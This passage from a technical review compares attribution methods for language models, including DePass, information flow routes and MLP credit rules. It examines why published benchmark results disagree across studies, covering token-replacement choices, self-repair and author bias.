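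Another problem is that their retention tests for components count any increase in the answer's probability as a success, although a subset that faithfully reproduced the original prediction would give 100% of the original probability. Keeping the top-ranked heads and neurons gave an average of 123.5% on Known 1000, and 187.6% in Qwen2.5-32B, because dropping the components that opposed the answer raised its probability. On the Alice-and-Bob task, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9, ahead of Layer-wise Target Propagation at 86.9.

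### Why the studies disagree

Information flow routes does worse than a random ranking on Known 1000 in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues. But in the tests by Liang and colleagues, it beats AttnLRP on all 13 tasks, measured by both RISE and MAS, and does so again on GPT-2 small.

Differences in the target and in what replaced the removed tokens may contribute to this result, but even together they aren't enough to explain it. A method that ignores the predicted token should be at less of a disadvantage when the target is a whole response than when it is one word. The replacement could matter too, since one study used zero vectors and the other used end-of-sequence tokens. But the GPT-2 study also used zero vectors and a single next token, and the method came within 0.001 of first place there.

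That leaves the models, the kind of text and the code. Information flow routes produces a graph of heads and positions, so ranking tokens requires an additional rule for turning the graph into scores, and different groups may have used different rules. In the results for Qwen3-4B, the method's scores were very close to those of attention rollout: 22.72 versus rollout's 22.31 on SQuAD, and −4.52 versus −3.46 on Known 1000. The version used there may share rollout's bias toward early tokens, though similar totals don't prove that the rankings were similar.

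The comparison is cleaner for DePass, because two groups tested it on the same model and dataset, Llama-2-7B and Known 1000. Hong and colleagues report that removing the tokens DePass ranked highest had a larger effect than removing those chosen by attention. Jantsch and colleagues found that it had a smaller effect, with average remaining probabilities of 7.55 for DePass, 6.53 for last-layer attention and 5.97 for mean attention. One group deleted the tokens and closed the gap, while the other replaced them with zero vectors, and this difference is a plausible cause of the disagreement.

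The deletion itself can considerably change the answer's probability. When Hong and colleagues removed the 10% of tokens that DePass ranked lowest, the probability still changed by 43.5% on average, compared with 80.8% for the top 10%. If a low score meant little influence, the first figure would be close to zero. Many of these prompts are only a few words long, and removing even a minor word can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Their measure also leaves out the direction of the change, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as a 50% change, the same as a fall from 20% to 10%.

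Plain attention may do well on SQuAD because the model can copy the answer from the passage, and the weights of a few heads may be enough to find it. Copying can't be the whole explanation, though, because last-layer attention also beat DePass on Known 1000, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

Contributions and intervention effects also differ because of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed component. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Alice". When an experimenter removes it, later heads that had contributed little add 1.5 more. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by only 0.5, even though the head contributed 2.0 in the original run. A frozen split can't predict this, because the later heads change their output only in the run without the head.

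Self-repair can explain why contributions overstate effects, but it is a weaker explanation for why the studies disagree. Each study tests its methods on the same model, so the model's ability to compensate is the same for every method. Self-repair could move a method from last place in one study to first in another only if the studies' models compensated in very different ways. The five studies don't measure self-repair separately, so we can't say how much of the gap it causes.

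It may also matter who runs the tests. In each of the five studies, the researchers' new method came first overall in their main comparison. DePass and FlashTrace both did worse when researchers with a competing method tested them. Newer methods may be better, but researchers also choose the datasets, what replaces the removed tokens, and the settings for the older methods. Jantsch and colleagues left AttnLRP out of their main comparison of token scores, although they use its softmax rule. They also report results from a single run of each experiment. A comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more convincing.

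### Changing one rule at a time

We can't tell from most of these comparisons which MLP rule is best, because the methods differ in several other ways. DeltaTrace, for example, also has its own rules for the softmax and normalisation, and it uses a reference run. In the DecompX ablation, Modarressi and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of the calculation and found that the scores got worse. This shows that including the blocks helps, but not which rule to use for them.

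Two experiments changed only the treatment of MLP blocks. In one, Hong and colleagues compared three rules inside DePass, and softmax shares did best when they deleted the top 10% of tokens. Softmax shares also did best in the retention test, where a smaller change is better. With the top half of the tokens kept, the answer's probability changed by 81.6% with softmax shares, 87.7% with the linear-norm rule and 92.3% with what appears to be the ratio rule. The choice of rule therefore makes a difference, but this test covers only one model and one set of short prompts, and its measure ignores whether the probability rose or fell.

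In the other experiment, Jantsch and colleagues varied how much credit the content branch of a gated MLP block receives, with the rest going to the gate. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher is better. They tested only some of the weights in both settings.

| Weight on the content branch | Ranking tokens, IMDb | Ranking heads and neurons, Alice-and-Bob task |
|---|---|---|
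| 0 | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 26.2 | 45.0 |

Assigning all the credit to the content branch, as Golden's linear maps do, gave the lowest score in both columns. For ranking tokens, weights between 0.2 and 0.5 worked about equally well. The weight mattered far more for ranking components, where giving most of the credit to the gate worked best. However, the component scores include the extra confidence that comes from dropping opposing parts, so they don't measure only how well a weight reproduces the original prediction.

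The same experiments show how freezing the attention weights affects the ranking. The IMDb score was 28.4 when all of a head's credit went to values and none to queries or keys, and 38.3 when half went to queries and keys. In this test, including the influence that a frozen split leaves out noticeably improved the ranking.

These figures also help explain DePass's poor result on IMDb. When Jantsch and colleagues put all the credit on values and the content branch, their method froze the same attention weights and normalisation scales as DePass does. It still scored 27.4, while DePass scored −15.84 in the main comparison. The samples may differ, since the default setting scored 38.3 in one set of results and 30.2 in the other, but that 8-point difference is small next to the 43-point gap. Frozen attention therefore can't be the main reason for DePass's poor result, which leaves the softmax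 rule for MLPs or a mistake in adapting it to gated blocks.

The softmax rule ranked tokens best on short factual prompts, but it may be the reason DePass did worse than chance on film reviews. The rule gives background credit to irrelevant tokens, and this credit grows with the length of the text, which could partly explain the result. Length alone doesn't explain it, because DePass scored 59.16 on SQuAD, far above the random ranking, and SQuAD passages are usually longer than these reviews. Repeating the three-rule comparison on IMDb would show whether the softmax rule caused the poor result. Neither of the two controlled experiments included the tangent or secant rule, so we don't yet know how those would rank tokens with the rest of the method held constant.
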